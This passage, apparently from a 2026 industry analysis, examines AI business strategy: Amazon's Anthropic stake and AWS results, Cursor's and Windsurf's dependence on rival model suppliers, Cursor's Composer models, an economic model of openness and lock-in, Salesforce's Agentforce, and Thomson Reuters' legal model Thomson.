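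Nova can still be useful without being at the frontier. Jassy said customers can adapt it in ways that other models don't allow, and Amazon doesn't have to share the revenue from it with another developer. Nova also gives Amazon a fallback for simple work if a supplier raises its prices. But a bank that wants the best coding agent won't choose Nova just because Amazon made it.

### Owning part of a leader

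An investor in a leading lab gains when the lab's value rises, but doesn't decide what the lab does. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the directors, according to Anthropic. Amazon had no vote when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, even though it could have earned fees and computing revenue from a general release.

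Amazon can't direct Anthropic's research either. If Amazon needed a model particularly good at running warehouses or helping people shop, it would have to persuade Anthropic to make one, adapt an existing model or train its own. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI came with a licence to OpenAI's models and methods, while the terms Zinner and Rijo describe for Amazon cover money, shares and computing capacity.

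Amazon's Anthropic shares also offset only part of the value it would lose by falling behind in AI. With a 23.8% stake, Amazon needs Anthropic's value to rise by about $4.2 billion to make up for each $1 billion lost in its own business.

Amazon has done far better than that, but mainly because it invested early. At $78 a share, $18 billion would buy only about 1.6% of Anthropic, and Anthropic would have to gain more than $60 billion in value to make up for each $1 billion lost. Other companies can't get the same protection now for anything close to what Amazon paid.

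The hedge also protects Amazon against only some risks. It pays off if Anthropic takes business from Amazon's own products. If Anthropic fails, Amazon loses the value of its stake in Anthropic and probably much of the $110 billion contract too, since Anthropic would have no money to pay the minimum. Investing in OpenAI reduces the damage if one lab fails, but not if demand for AI falls everywhere, because Amazon would then have two troubled investments as well as empty data centres.

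### What competition authorities found

Authorities have examined these partnerships but have not stopped them. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it couldn't review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic under its merger rules, because Anthropic's UK turnover and the two companies' combined share of supply were both too small. It therefore didn't decide whether the partnership harmed competition. Anthropic is many times larger now, so a new review might reach that question.

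Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission studied Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's with Microsoft. In January 2025 they reported that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The investors also got some rights to be consulted and to see sensitive information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to change suppliers and for other developers to get computing power and hire skilled people. They did not find that any company had broken the law.

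Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms, which might affect how they allocate computing and how hard they promote its models.

The form of the investments may make further action less likely. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) notes that non-voting shares have historically kept such deals out of formal merger reviews. But an investor can have influence without votes if it supplies computing power and brings in many customers.

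### Results in 2026

AWS has grown faster in each quarter of 2026. Amazon's total profit is a poor guide to how well the business is doing because it depends so much on changes in the value of Anthropic's shares. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from Anthropic, more than three times AWS's operating profit of $16.6 billion. The first-quarter gain in the table comes from The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years*, and the third-quarter gain comes from Cape Fear Advisors.

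| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue | $37.6 billion | about $42.2 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Growth in a year | 28% | 37% | 39% |
| Gain on Anthropic, before tax | $16.8 billion | most of $53.4 billion | $0.04 billion |

AWS's operating profit, which excludes these gains, rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in the year to the third quarter. That is about 39% of revenue, up from 35%, so selling AI has not yet made the cloud business less profitable overall.

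Amazon publishes much less about AI sales alone. In the first quarter they reached an annual rate of more than $15 billion, according to Amazon (2026), or about a tenth of AWS's revenue. In the third quarter Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much. Jassy called Bedrock a multibillion-dollar service but didn't give a revenue figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of AWS's growth comes from the marketplace and how much from renting chips to a few labs.

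The results are also weaker evidence for the strategy than they look, because computing is scarce. Jassy said that customers take new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it. In such a market, a cloud provider can grow quickly whether or not customers care about a wide choice of models. Growth will be a better test of the strategy once customers can easily get computing elsewhere.

This strategy is expensive, even though Amazon leaves most frontier training to others. It expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). The total includes robots and satellites as well as data centres, but it is over $75 billion more than Meta expects to spend. In the year to September, Amazon's capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. Its shares fell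 7% after the results, partly because of this spending and partly because of weak retail sales.

Amazon's data centres can run any lab's models, so the company can still use the centres when one model fails. But it needs total demand to keep growing, and it plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

### Whether the marketplace wins whichever model leads

Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, with most customers using several of them. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that he thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, Amazon's main service for renting computers. As a precedent, he mentioned TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models, which people expected to dominate until PyTorch became much bigger. The example shows that an early leader can lose, but it is weak evidence for a market of many equal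 competitors, since one dominant tool replaced another.

Labs also have other ways to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, but only to 48% in the first half of 2026. About half of Anthropic's sales are made outside the clouds, and the clouds have to compete for the rest. Amazon still earns money from a direct sale if Anthropic runs the request on Amazon's chips, but it loses the fee and some of its contact with the customer.

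Claude is available on all three of the largest clouds, and OpenAI can now sell on any cloud, so customers can get the best-known models without choosing Amazon. Offering a range of models may do more to keep existing AWS customers than to attract new ones. If Google regained the lead with a Gemini model that it sold only through its own cloud, Amazon would have no equivalent to offer on Bedrock.

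The shortage of computing gives both Amazon and the labs bargaining power. Amazon can ask for ten-year minimum payments because labs badly need capacity, and labs can ask for investment because they are such large customers. Anthropic has also avoided depending on one supplier by running Claude on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it can move work between them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google has a larger minimum contract with Anthropic than Amazon does, although Amazon has invested in Anthropic since 2023.

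Google's cloud is also the best comparison for Amazon's whole strategy, because Google sells other companies' models, designs its own chips and trains a model near the frontier. Its revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter, to $30.7 billion. The increase was about $15.6 billion, compared with about $13.0 billion at AWS, which is about one and a half times the size. Some of Google's growth came from renting computing to Anthropic, so Gemini doesn't account for all of it. But a neutral marketplace has not grown faster than a cloud with a strong model of its own, even in a year when Google's model was behind.

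## Cursor and Windsurf: depending on suppliers that also compete

Amazon's suppliers need its data centres, so they have a good reason to keep selling to it. Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, had much less bargaining power. They grew by paying for access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell their own coding agents. In 2025 Anthropic stopped most of its direct sales to Windsurf, and in 2026 OpenAI gave Cursor notice, in both cases because of who was buying the company.

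### What a coding tool adds to a model

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open files, run programs and check whether its code works. This software is called a *harness*, and it makes up most of what a customer gets from Cursor.

Suppose a developer complains that a job reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded. The harness searches the project for relevant files, by exact words and by meaning, and sends them to the model with the complaint, the earlier conversation and a list of tools the model may use. The model might request another search of the code or a test run. The harness does this and sends back the result, and the process repeats until the model has a fix. The developer sees the changed lines and can accept or reject them.

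The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes this case. The real cause was a fault in a tool that converts code into a form that can run, and the system's logs also contained unrelated warnings. Even a very good model would probably fail at this task if the harness didn't give it the logs.

Cursor has since extended the harness to other parts of a programmer's job. *Introducing Projects* (Lindh) describes a coordinator that tracks work over months and delegates tasks to thousands of agents. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka) presents another addition that watches each change until it is in use and steps in if something breaks.

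A harness can also send different requests to different models. Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. A company can build all of this without training a model, but its suppliers can build it too. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, which are harnesses for their own models.

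### How Windsurf lost Claude

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, it didn't give Windsurf direct access. In early June Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling Windsurf for Claude 3 models.

Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf had to look for Claude capacity from other cloud providers, and it let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts.

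Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. The shortage was real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld computing power from Windsurf in particular.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July 2025 Google hired Mohan and some of Windsurf's researchers and licensed its technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.4 billion. A few days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company, including the product and the brand, and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. The product had hardly changed in those six weeks, so the main reason for the cut-off was almost certainly that OpenAI might come to own Windsurf.

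### The margin squeeze

Cursor avoided Windsurf's fate and grew very quickly in 2025, announcing in November that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. But a company that builds on other companies' models can lose money as it grows, because every request adds to what it pays its suppliers.

Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a coding tool, and the tool's maker pays $16 for the models that customer uses. That leaves $4 for staff, marketing and profit. If model costs rise by a quarter, nothing is left, and if they rise by more, the company loses money on the subscription even before it pays its staff. Costs can rise this much even if no supplier raises its prices, because customers may use agents more.

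A few heavy users can raise the average cost of serving a subscriber. If nine of ten subscribers cost $10 a month each to serve and the tenth costs $70, the average is $16. If the tenth then doubles their use, the average rises to $23, even though the other nine haven't changed theirs.

The supplier pays only the cost of inference for its own tool. Epoch AI estimates that inference cost Anthropic about 60% of its revenue in 2025. At that ratio, tokens that Anthropic sells for $16 cost it $9.60.

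| Per subscriber per month | Tool that rents the model | Supplier's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of model use | $16.00 | $9.60 |
| Left over at a price of $20 | $4.00 | $10.40 |
| Left over at a price of $15 | −$1.00 | $5.40 |

At $15, the supplier still has more left over than the independent tool had at $20. This is a *margin squeeze*, in which a company sells an input to its competitors and leaves them too small a gap between the price of the input and the price of the finished product. The supplier can do this unintentionally by cutting the price of its own tool to compete with another lab. But it has to recover its training costs from what is left over, so it can't cut prices indefinitely.

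PYMNTS's *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* (2026) reported in July that Cursor was itself developing a general agent for office work, which would compete with products from both of its main suppliers.

A tool maker can limit how much each customer uses, charge more, or send easier requests to cheaper models. If half of the $16 of work moves to a model that costs a quarter as much, the bill falls to $10 and the margin rises to $10. Model costs could then double before the company lost money. Cursor chose to train its own cheaper model.

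### Composer, built on Kimi

The main strength of Cursor's first Composer model was speed. Sacra's *Cursor builds Composer for fast coding* cites the company's claim that the model is four times faster than similarly capable models and finishes most turns in under 30 seconds.

Cursor's March 2026 model, Composer 2, is built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose K2.5 after testing candidate models' programming knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code and kept track of changing information. It trained K2.5 further on a large collection of text, mostly code. Then it used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

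Cursor trained the model in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools it would have in the real product. For each problem, the model generated several attempts and Cursor rewarded the good ones. Cursor also rewarded clear communication and penalised bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It sometimes had to add new rewards because of habits that appeared only during training, such as putting long passages of reasoning into code comments.

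Another part of the reward makes the model quick on easy tasks without cutting short its work on hard ones, because the penalty for effort rises more slowly as the effort grows. With one simple choice of settings, the penalty for x units of effort is 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Five unnecessary units then add 2 to the penalty on a task that needs 3 units, but only about 0.5 on a task that needs 99.

For long tasks, the model learns to summarise its work when it runs out of room for more text. The reward for the finished task also applies to the summaries, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed later.

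The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Composer 2 scores of 61.7 and 73.7 on the public coding tests Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual, and 61.3 on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' sessions. A typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and has a much shorter description. These tasks are closer to real work, but a company that designs both the model and the test may unintentionally favour its own model.

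The next version, Composer 2.5, came out on 18 May 2026 and has more convincing outside results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it ranked third overall among coding agents in Artificial Analysis' tests, and second on both time and cost per task. It costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a quarter of what OpenAI later charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. A faster mode costs $3 for input and $15 for output.

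Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. A developer found the name in data that Cursor's API returned, and co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged the omission, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under a commercial agreement.

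Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of K2.5, and Cursor's share of its computing was 85%, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). Together with Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5, these shares give a rough idea of the scale.

| | Kimi base | Cursor's own training | Total |
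|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

If these figures are right, training Composer 2.5 took more than half as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and by May 2026 Cursor was training at the same scale as some companies that build general-purpose models from scratch. Starting from Kimi saved only 15% of the computing, but Cursor also didn't have to run the experiments that went into developing the base model.

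Only a company with many customers can justify this expense. If its own model saves $6 per subscriber per month, as in the example above, the company needs about 1.4 million subscribers to recover the cost of a $100 million training programme within a year.

### What Cursor learns from its users

The maker of a coding tool learns which suggestions programmers keep, information that a company selling only the model may not get. In September 2025, Cursor explained how it uses this data to train Tab, the small model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types.

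In Cursor's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

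Composer's tasks are harder to judge this way, because a programmer may accept a large change and discover a week later that it was wrong. According to the technical report, Cursor uses experience less directly. It chose practice problems that reflect what people most often ask its agent to do, and it updates CursorBench as their requests change. A typical task in the benchmark's third version required changing more than twice as many lines of code as one in the first.

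### SpaceX buys Cursor, and OpenAI gives notice

Training at this scale made Cursor dependent on computing power instead. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to speed up its training. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, wrote that the companies meant it to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Cursor's suppliers sold.

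SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August in a deal that valued Cursor at $60 billion. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it can't be confident that SpaceX will respect OpenAI's terms of service. It accuses Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022, of breaking an earlier contract, and says Musk admitted under oath that his AI company had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI set 12 November as the last day and said it wouldn't supply new models before then.

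The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* treats the decision as part of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The feud may well have played a part, but Anthropic had acted similarly towards Windsurf without one.

| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Buyer | OpenAI, which never completed the deal | SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days |
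| Own coding model | Yes, but weaker than Claude | Composer, and then Grok |
| Outcome | Access restored under another owner | Access continues, with no end date announced |

A programmer can connect a personal OpenAI account to Cursor, but several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies (Popular AI, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, 2026). OpenAI later extended the deadline (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

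The renaming took place on 30 November. Grok Build keeps Cursor's harness and still offers models from Anthropic and Google as well as open-weight ones. It can import settings from Claude Code and continue conversations started there or in Codex, which makes it easier for users of either tool to switch. By November, Cursor's website listed Grok under its models and no longer listed Composer.

凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) reports from SpaceX's accounts that Cursor brought in $608 million in the 48 days between the purchase and the end of September. That is an annual pace of about $4.6 billion, more than four times the level Cursor had announced ten months earlier. But the dispute with OpenAI had only just begun, and customers still had access to the existing GPT models throughout this period.

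### An economic model of openness and lock-in

When a company like Cursor chooses a supplier, it also has to consider how hard it would be to leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice mathematically and names Cursor as an example of such a customer.

The paper's model has two periods and three companies. A developer sells access to an AI model. A customer, called the deployer, adapts that AI model into an application for its users. In the second period, a competing developer arrives with its own AI model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

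The developer first chooses a fee, w, for each unit of use, and a level of *openness*, η. Openness covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. The customer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into its application. More effort makes the application better, so people use it more, and the customer earns θ for each unit of use. Adapting the model costs cQ²/(1 + η), where c sets the general level of costs. The customer's profit is therefore

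(θ − w)Q − cQ²/(1 + η),

which is highest when Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c). A lower fee and greater openness both lead to a better application.

In the second period, experience makes the old supplier's model cheaper to adapt, because the customer has learned its strengths and weaknesses. This divides the cost by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is the first period's effort and k measures how much the customer learns from use. Openness helps the competitor, because the customer can reuse published tools and information with the new model. That divides the cost of switching by 1 + η₁, where η₁ is the first period's openness. Both suppliers offer the same fee and openness in the second period, so the customer stays if

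kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

The developer has three sensible strategies, and the best one depends on k. The next table applies the formulas to values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations (θ = 5, c = 1, a high fee of 2.5, a low fee of 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5).

| Learning, k | Best strategy | First fee | Openness | Customer's effort | Customer later | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
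| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves | 7.8 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | Stays | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays | 9.0 |

When customers learn little from using the model, keeping them is expensive, so the developer opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets them leave. When they learn somewhat more, the developer earns more by restricting openness to make leaving harder. When they learn a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use, because customers with that much experience will stay even if the model is fairly open.

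A law requiring full openness could therefore backfire. In the last row of the table, the developer could no longer keep its customer, so it would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The customer's effort in the first period would fall from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model had become easier to adapt. The customer's effort in the second period would rise from 12.9 to 14.1, because the competitor's model would be easier to adapt too. Xu and colleagues call this outcome an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain.

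### What the model explains about Cursor and Windsurf

Openness does let a customer do more, as in the model. Cursor had Kimi's weights, so it could train Kimi further with several times as much computing as Moonshot had used. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell that kind of access to their best models.

Lock-in seems weaker for Cursor than in the main version of Xu and colleagues' model. Much of what Cursor had learned, such as its test tasks, simulated sessions and tools, works with any AI model. Cursor released a joint model with SpaceXAI about three months after they announced their partnership, although SpaceXAI's computing power and existing research must have helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues also analyse a version in which experience carries over to a new supplier. In that version, the old supplier finds it harder to keep the customer, and the openness trap can disappear.

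They suggest that a company could measure this by giving its teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing what it costs each team to reach the same quality on new tasks with that model and with another. A tool maker would learn from the result how much it could lose by switching models, and the test would cost very little compared with training a model.

The model explains the two cut-offs less well. Its developer loses a customer only when the customer finds a better offer, but Windsurf wanted to keep buying Claude and Anthropic refused to sell. In the main version, the developer also has no application of its own to protect. The model also assumes that the two AI models are equally capable, so the customer can always replace one with the other. But a coding tool that loses the best model for difficult work may lose users immediately, however well it has adapted the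 alternative.

The analysis of mergers fits Cursor better. When a developer and its customer merge, the customer no longer pays a fee for the model, so it puts more effort into the application. But it also commits to the developer's model and may miss a better one from someone else. Xu and colleagues find that the merger benefits the companies and their users when learning is strong, but can hurt them when learning is weak.

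SpaceX has tried to avoid that drawback by keeping other companies' models in Grok Build, but those companies have to agree. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stop supplying their models, Grok Build will have to rely mainly on Grok, Google's models and open-weight ones. SpaceX's purchase protects Cursor from a margin squeeze only on the work that programmers are willing to give to Grok.

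## Salesforce and Thomson Reuters: business software on others' models

Salesforce, like Cursor, sells agents that run mainly on rented models. Before it sold agents, it already had a large business selling software that companies use to keep records of their customers, sales and complaints. Thomson Reuters, which sells software and databases to lawyers and accountants, also began with rented models, but has since trained an open-weight model further on its own legal and tax material.

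### What Salesforce puts around a model

Salesforce's agents, called Agentforce, answer customers' questions and do office work such as updating sales records. Between the model and those records sits middleware. Suppose a passenger asks an airline for a $300 refund. In simplified form, the middleware handles the request like this:

1. It finds the passenger's booking, fare and earlier complaints.
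2. It checks what the agent may see. The agent can read the booking, but not the full card number or other passengers' records.
3. It applies the airline's workflow, for example that agents can approve refunds of up to $200 and managers must approve larger ones.
4. It chooses a model and sends it the relevant records and instructions. A cheap model can sort the request, and a stronger one can deal with a complicated explanation.
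5. The model proposes a refund. The middleware finds that $300 is over the limit and passes the case to a manager.
6. It records what the model received, what it proposed and who approved the payment.

Ordinary software enforces the limit, so the refund still needs a manager's approval even if the model misreads the rules or the passenger talks it into paying. The airline can also change models without rewriting the rules, though it would have to test the new model's proposals.

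The model is a small part of Agentforce's cost. Salesforce (2025) reports that by December 2025 Agentforce had processed more than 3.2 trillion tokens and was bringing in over $500 million a year. At GPT-6.1 Sol's output price of $10 per million, those tokens would cost about $32 million. A supplier's price rise would therefore hurt Salesforce much less than it would hurt a coding tool that spends most of its subscription income on models.

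### How much Agentforce sells

Salesforce had signed 9,500 paid Agentforce deals by December 2025. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put the product's revenue at about $1.2 billion a year. Salesforce said that month that this revenue had grown 240% in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). In December it said its agents and AI features had handled 7.2 billion tasks in a quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period. Revenue is a better measure than the number of tasks because a task can be large or trivial.

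That revenue is still less than 3% of the roughly $46 billion Salesforce expects to take in this fiscal year. The increase from $500 million to $1.2 billion equals less than 2% of the company's sales, and some customers may have paid for agents by cutting back on other Salesforce products.

Two larger figures are easy to misread because they include more than agents. The $3.9 billion that EconoTimes reports also includes Data 360, which combines a company's scattered customer data. Salesforce (2026) now reports much of its revenue under "Agentforce Apps", which covers its applications in general, including sales and service programs it sold long before it had agents.

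TechRadar reports that many customers aren't sure their data is ready for agents. If an airline keeps bookings in one system and complaints in another, and the two have conflicting records of who a passenger is, a better model won't help much.

### Control over customer data

On 2 December 2026 Salesforce released ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets ChatGPT use a company's Salesforce records, so a salesperson can update a deal by talking to ChatGPT. Salesforce had already built similar connections for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Salesforce's Desiree Motamedi told reporters that "the permissions, the workflows, the controls that companies have already established carry through" (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

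OpenAI and Anthropic need this kind of access to make their own agents useful in sales departments, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with Salesforce. Windsurf and Cursor had nothing comparable to withhold when their suppliers cut them off or gave notice.

The protection has limits. Customers own the records and can move them to another system, although rebuilding years of permissions and workflows would take a lot of work. The connections also make it easier to work without opening Salesforce's own programs, and Salesforce has traditionally charged for each employee who uses those programs.

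Suppose a company pays Salesforce $100 a month for each of 1,000 employees. If agents let the company manage with 800 employees, Salesforce loses $20,000 a month in revenue. At $1 per agent conversation, Salesforce would need 20,000 conversations a month to replace that revenue, and more to cover the cost of the models. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, calls per-employee seats "durable".

### The fall in software shares

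Investors were less confident. At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, including one for legal tasks. Shares in software and data companies fell sharply in the following days, and Thomson Reuters lost more than a tenth of its value in one day. Investors feared that companies would buy an agent from an AI lab instead of specialised software. CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings* reports that Benioff had dismissed this fear two months earlier as a "false narrative".

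Salesforce's sales haven't fallen since. Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $11.6 billion, 13% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). But $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce bought in November 2025. Without it, revenue grew by between 8% and 9%, close to the previous year's 9%. AI hasn't visibly damaged the business or made it grow faster. Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%, so the cost of models hasn't pushed it down either.

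Salesforce's shares still fell more than 10% after the December results because the company forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter. Part of the slowdown is due to the comparison with year-earlier figures, which already include most of a quarter of Informatica's sales.

Current sales are also slow to show whether the fear is justified, because business customers sign contracts that last for years. Benioff says Salesforce has been making its contracts longer, which protects its revenue but also means that a customer's decision to leave may not show up in the accounts for some time. Salesforce (2026) reported that contracted revenue due within twelve months grew 14% in the year to July, and the company expects 9% growth for the quarter to January.

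Salesforce is meanwhile spending about $12 billion, ten times Agentforce's annual revenue in August, on three other software companies. It paid $3.6 billion for Fin, a customer service startup, and has agreed to buy Braze, which makes marketing software, and Cresta, which automates customer service.

### Why retrieval and light fine-tuning fell short

Thomson Reuters' main AI product is CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers. An early version used an OpenAI model that the company had fine-tuned on about 30,000 legal questions. Lawyers and engineers spent 4,000 hours preparing those questions, according to Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*.

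Thomson Reuters also tried a cheap method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small correction to it. If one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full training can change all 16.8 million of them. LoRA trains two thin grids of 4,096 by, say, 16 numbers and adds their product to the original. The two grids contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the models got better at the tasks Thomson Reuters trained them on and worse at others.

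Retrieval software searches a company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. This works well when a passage contains the answer, but badly when the task depends on how a whole system works and that system wasn't in the model's training data.

C3 AI sells software for building business applications. Its programs use a proprietary "Type System" that doesn't appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of C3's internal coding tests. When C3 ran frontier models as agents with tools, so that they could look things up repeatedly and correct their mistakes, they passed about 60%, but an answer took roughly two minutes. A programmer who could spot the failures and ask again would wait more than three minutes on average for a correct answer.

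C3 therefore trains its own model, Narwhal, for documentation, customer support and coding in its system. It has done this for five generations, starting again from stronger open-weight models as they came out. The two pass rates are why C3 wanted to train a model, but they don't measure how much the training helped. Five generations of training suggest that C3 thinks it was worth the cost.

### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

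Thomson Reuters built the large version of its model, Thomson, from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026).

Thomson Reuters began with the model's values, using written principles from an open public project to change how it handles contested subjects. On a test of political neutrality, the score rose from 51.5% for Qwen to 85.3% after this stage and 97.3% for the finished model. Neutrality matters to Thomson Reuters because it owns a news agency and builds on a Chinese model.

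The company then did *continued pre-training*, which further trains the model to predict text, using a new selection of documents. The company has several trillion tokens of legal, tax, news and other material, and trained on a mixture of 200 billion tokens. Continued pre-training changes the model's knowledge, while post-training mainly changes how the model uses it.

Thomson Reuters post-trained the model using *direct preference optimisation* and reinforcement learning. The first method uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question to make the model more likely to produce the better one. The reinforcement learning included rewards for accurate citations. The company also trained the model to do long research tasks with search tools. In the company's research system, a planner splits a question into topics, separate workers search for evidence on each, and a reporter with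 no access to the tools writes the answer from what they found.

All of this training could make the model forget other skills, so the team took three standard precautions: it mixed general material into the new data, limited how far the parameters could move, and penalised the model when its answers drifted too far from the original model's. It also ran a small set of general tests throughout training to catch any lost skills before paying for the next stage.

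### What Thomson cost and what it achieves

The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Running all of them for three weeks would come to about 185,000 chip-hours at $2.40 each, so the figure is plausible. The whole project cost about $40 million over two years, including staff, experiments and payments to experts. The final run was about 1% of that, an even smaller share than at the labs Denain and Wu studied.

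About 30 scientists and engineers did the core work. Some of them joined when Thomson Reuters bought the startup Safe Sign. The team could also call on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts, a group few companies could hire quickly.

Chen and colleagues tested Thomson against its base model and several others on 24 benchmarks, some of them the company's own. These are some of the results, in percent:

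| | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 79.5 |
| Average of ten legal tests | 73.3 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Long legal tasks for agents | 70.6 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 33.5 | 82.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 71.4 |
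| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | 72.7 | 78.2 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 66.8 | 57.4 |

The paper presents this as equivalent to up to seven months of progress by the leading labs, on a very small budget. The legal results support that fairly well, since Thomson matches Opus 4.8 on the legal average and improves on its base model by five points.

Political neutrality and long documents account for just over half of Thomson's improvement in the overall average. On the other 22 tests, it gained less than three points on average. Without the neutrality test, Thomson averages 77.7% and Kimi K3 averages 77.6%, so Thomson Reuters could have got much the same average by waiting for K3, which came out in July 2026. But K3 uses six times as many parameters per token, so it costs more to run, and it did worse on the legal tests.

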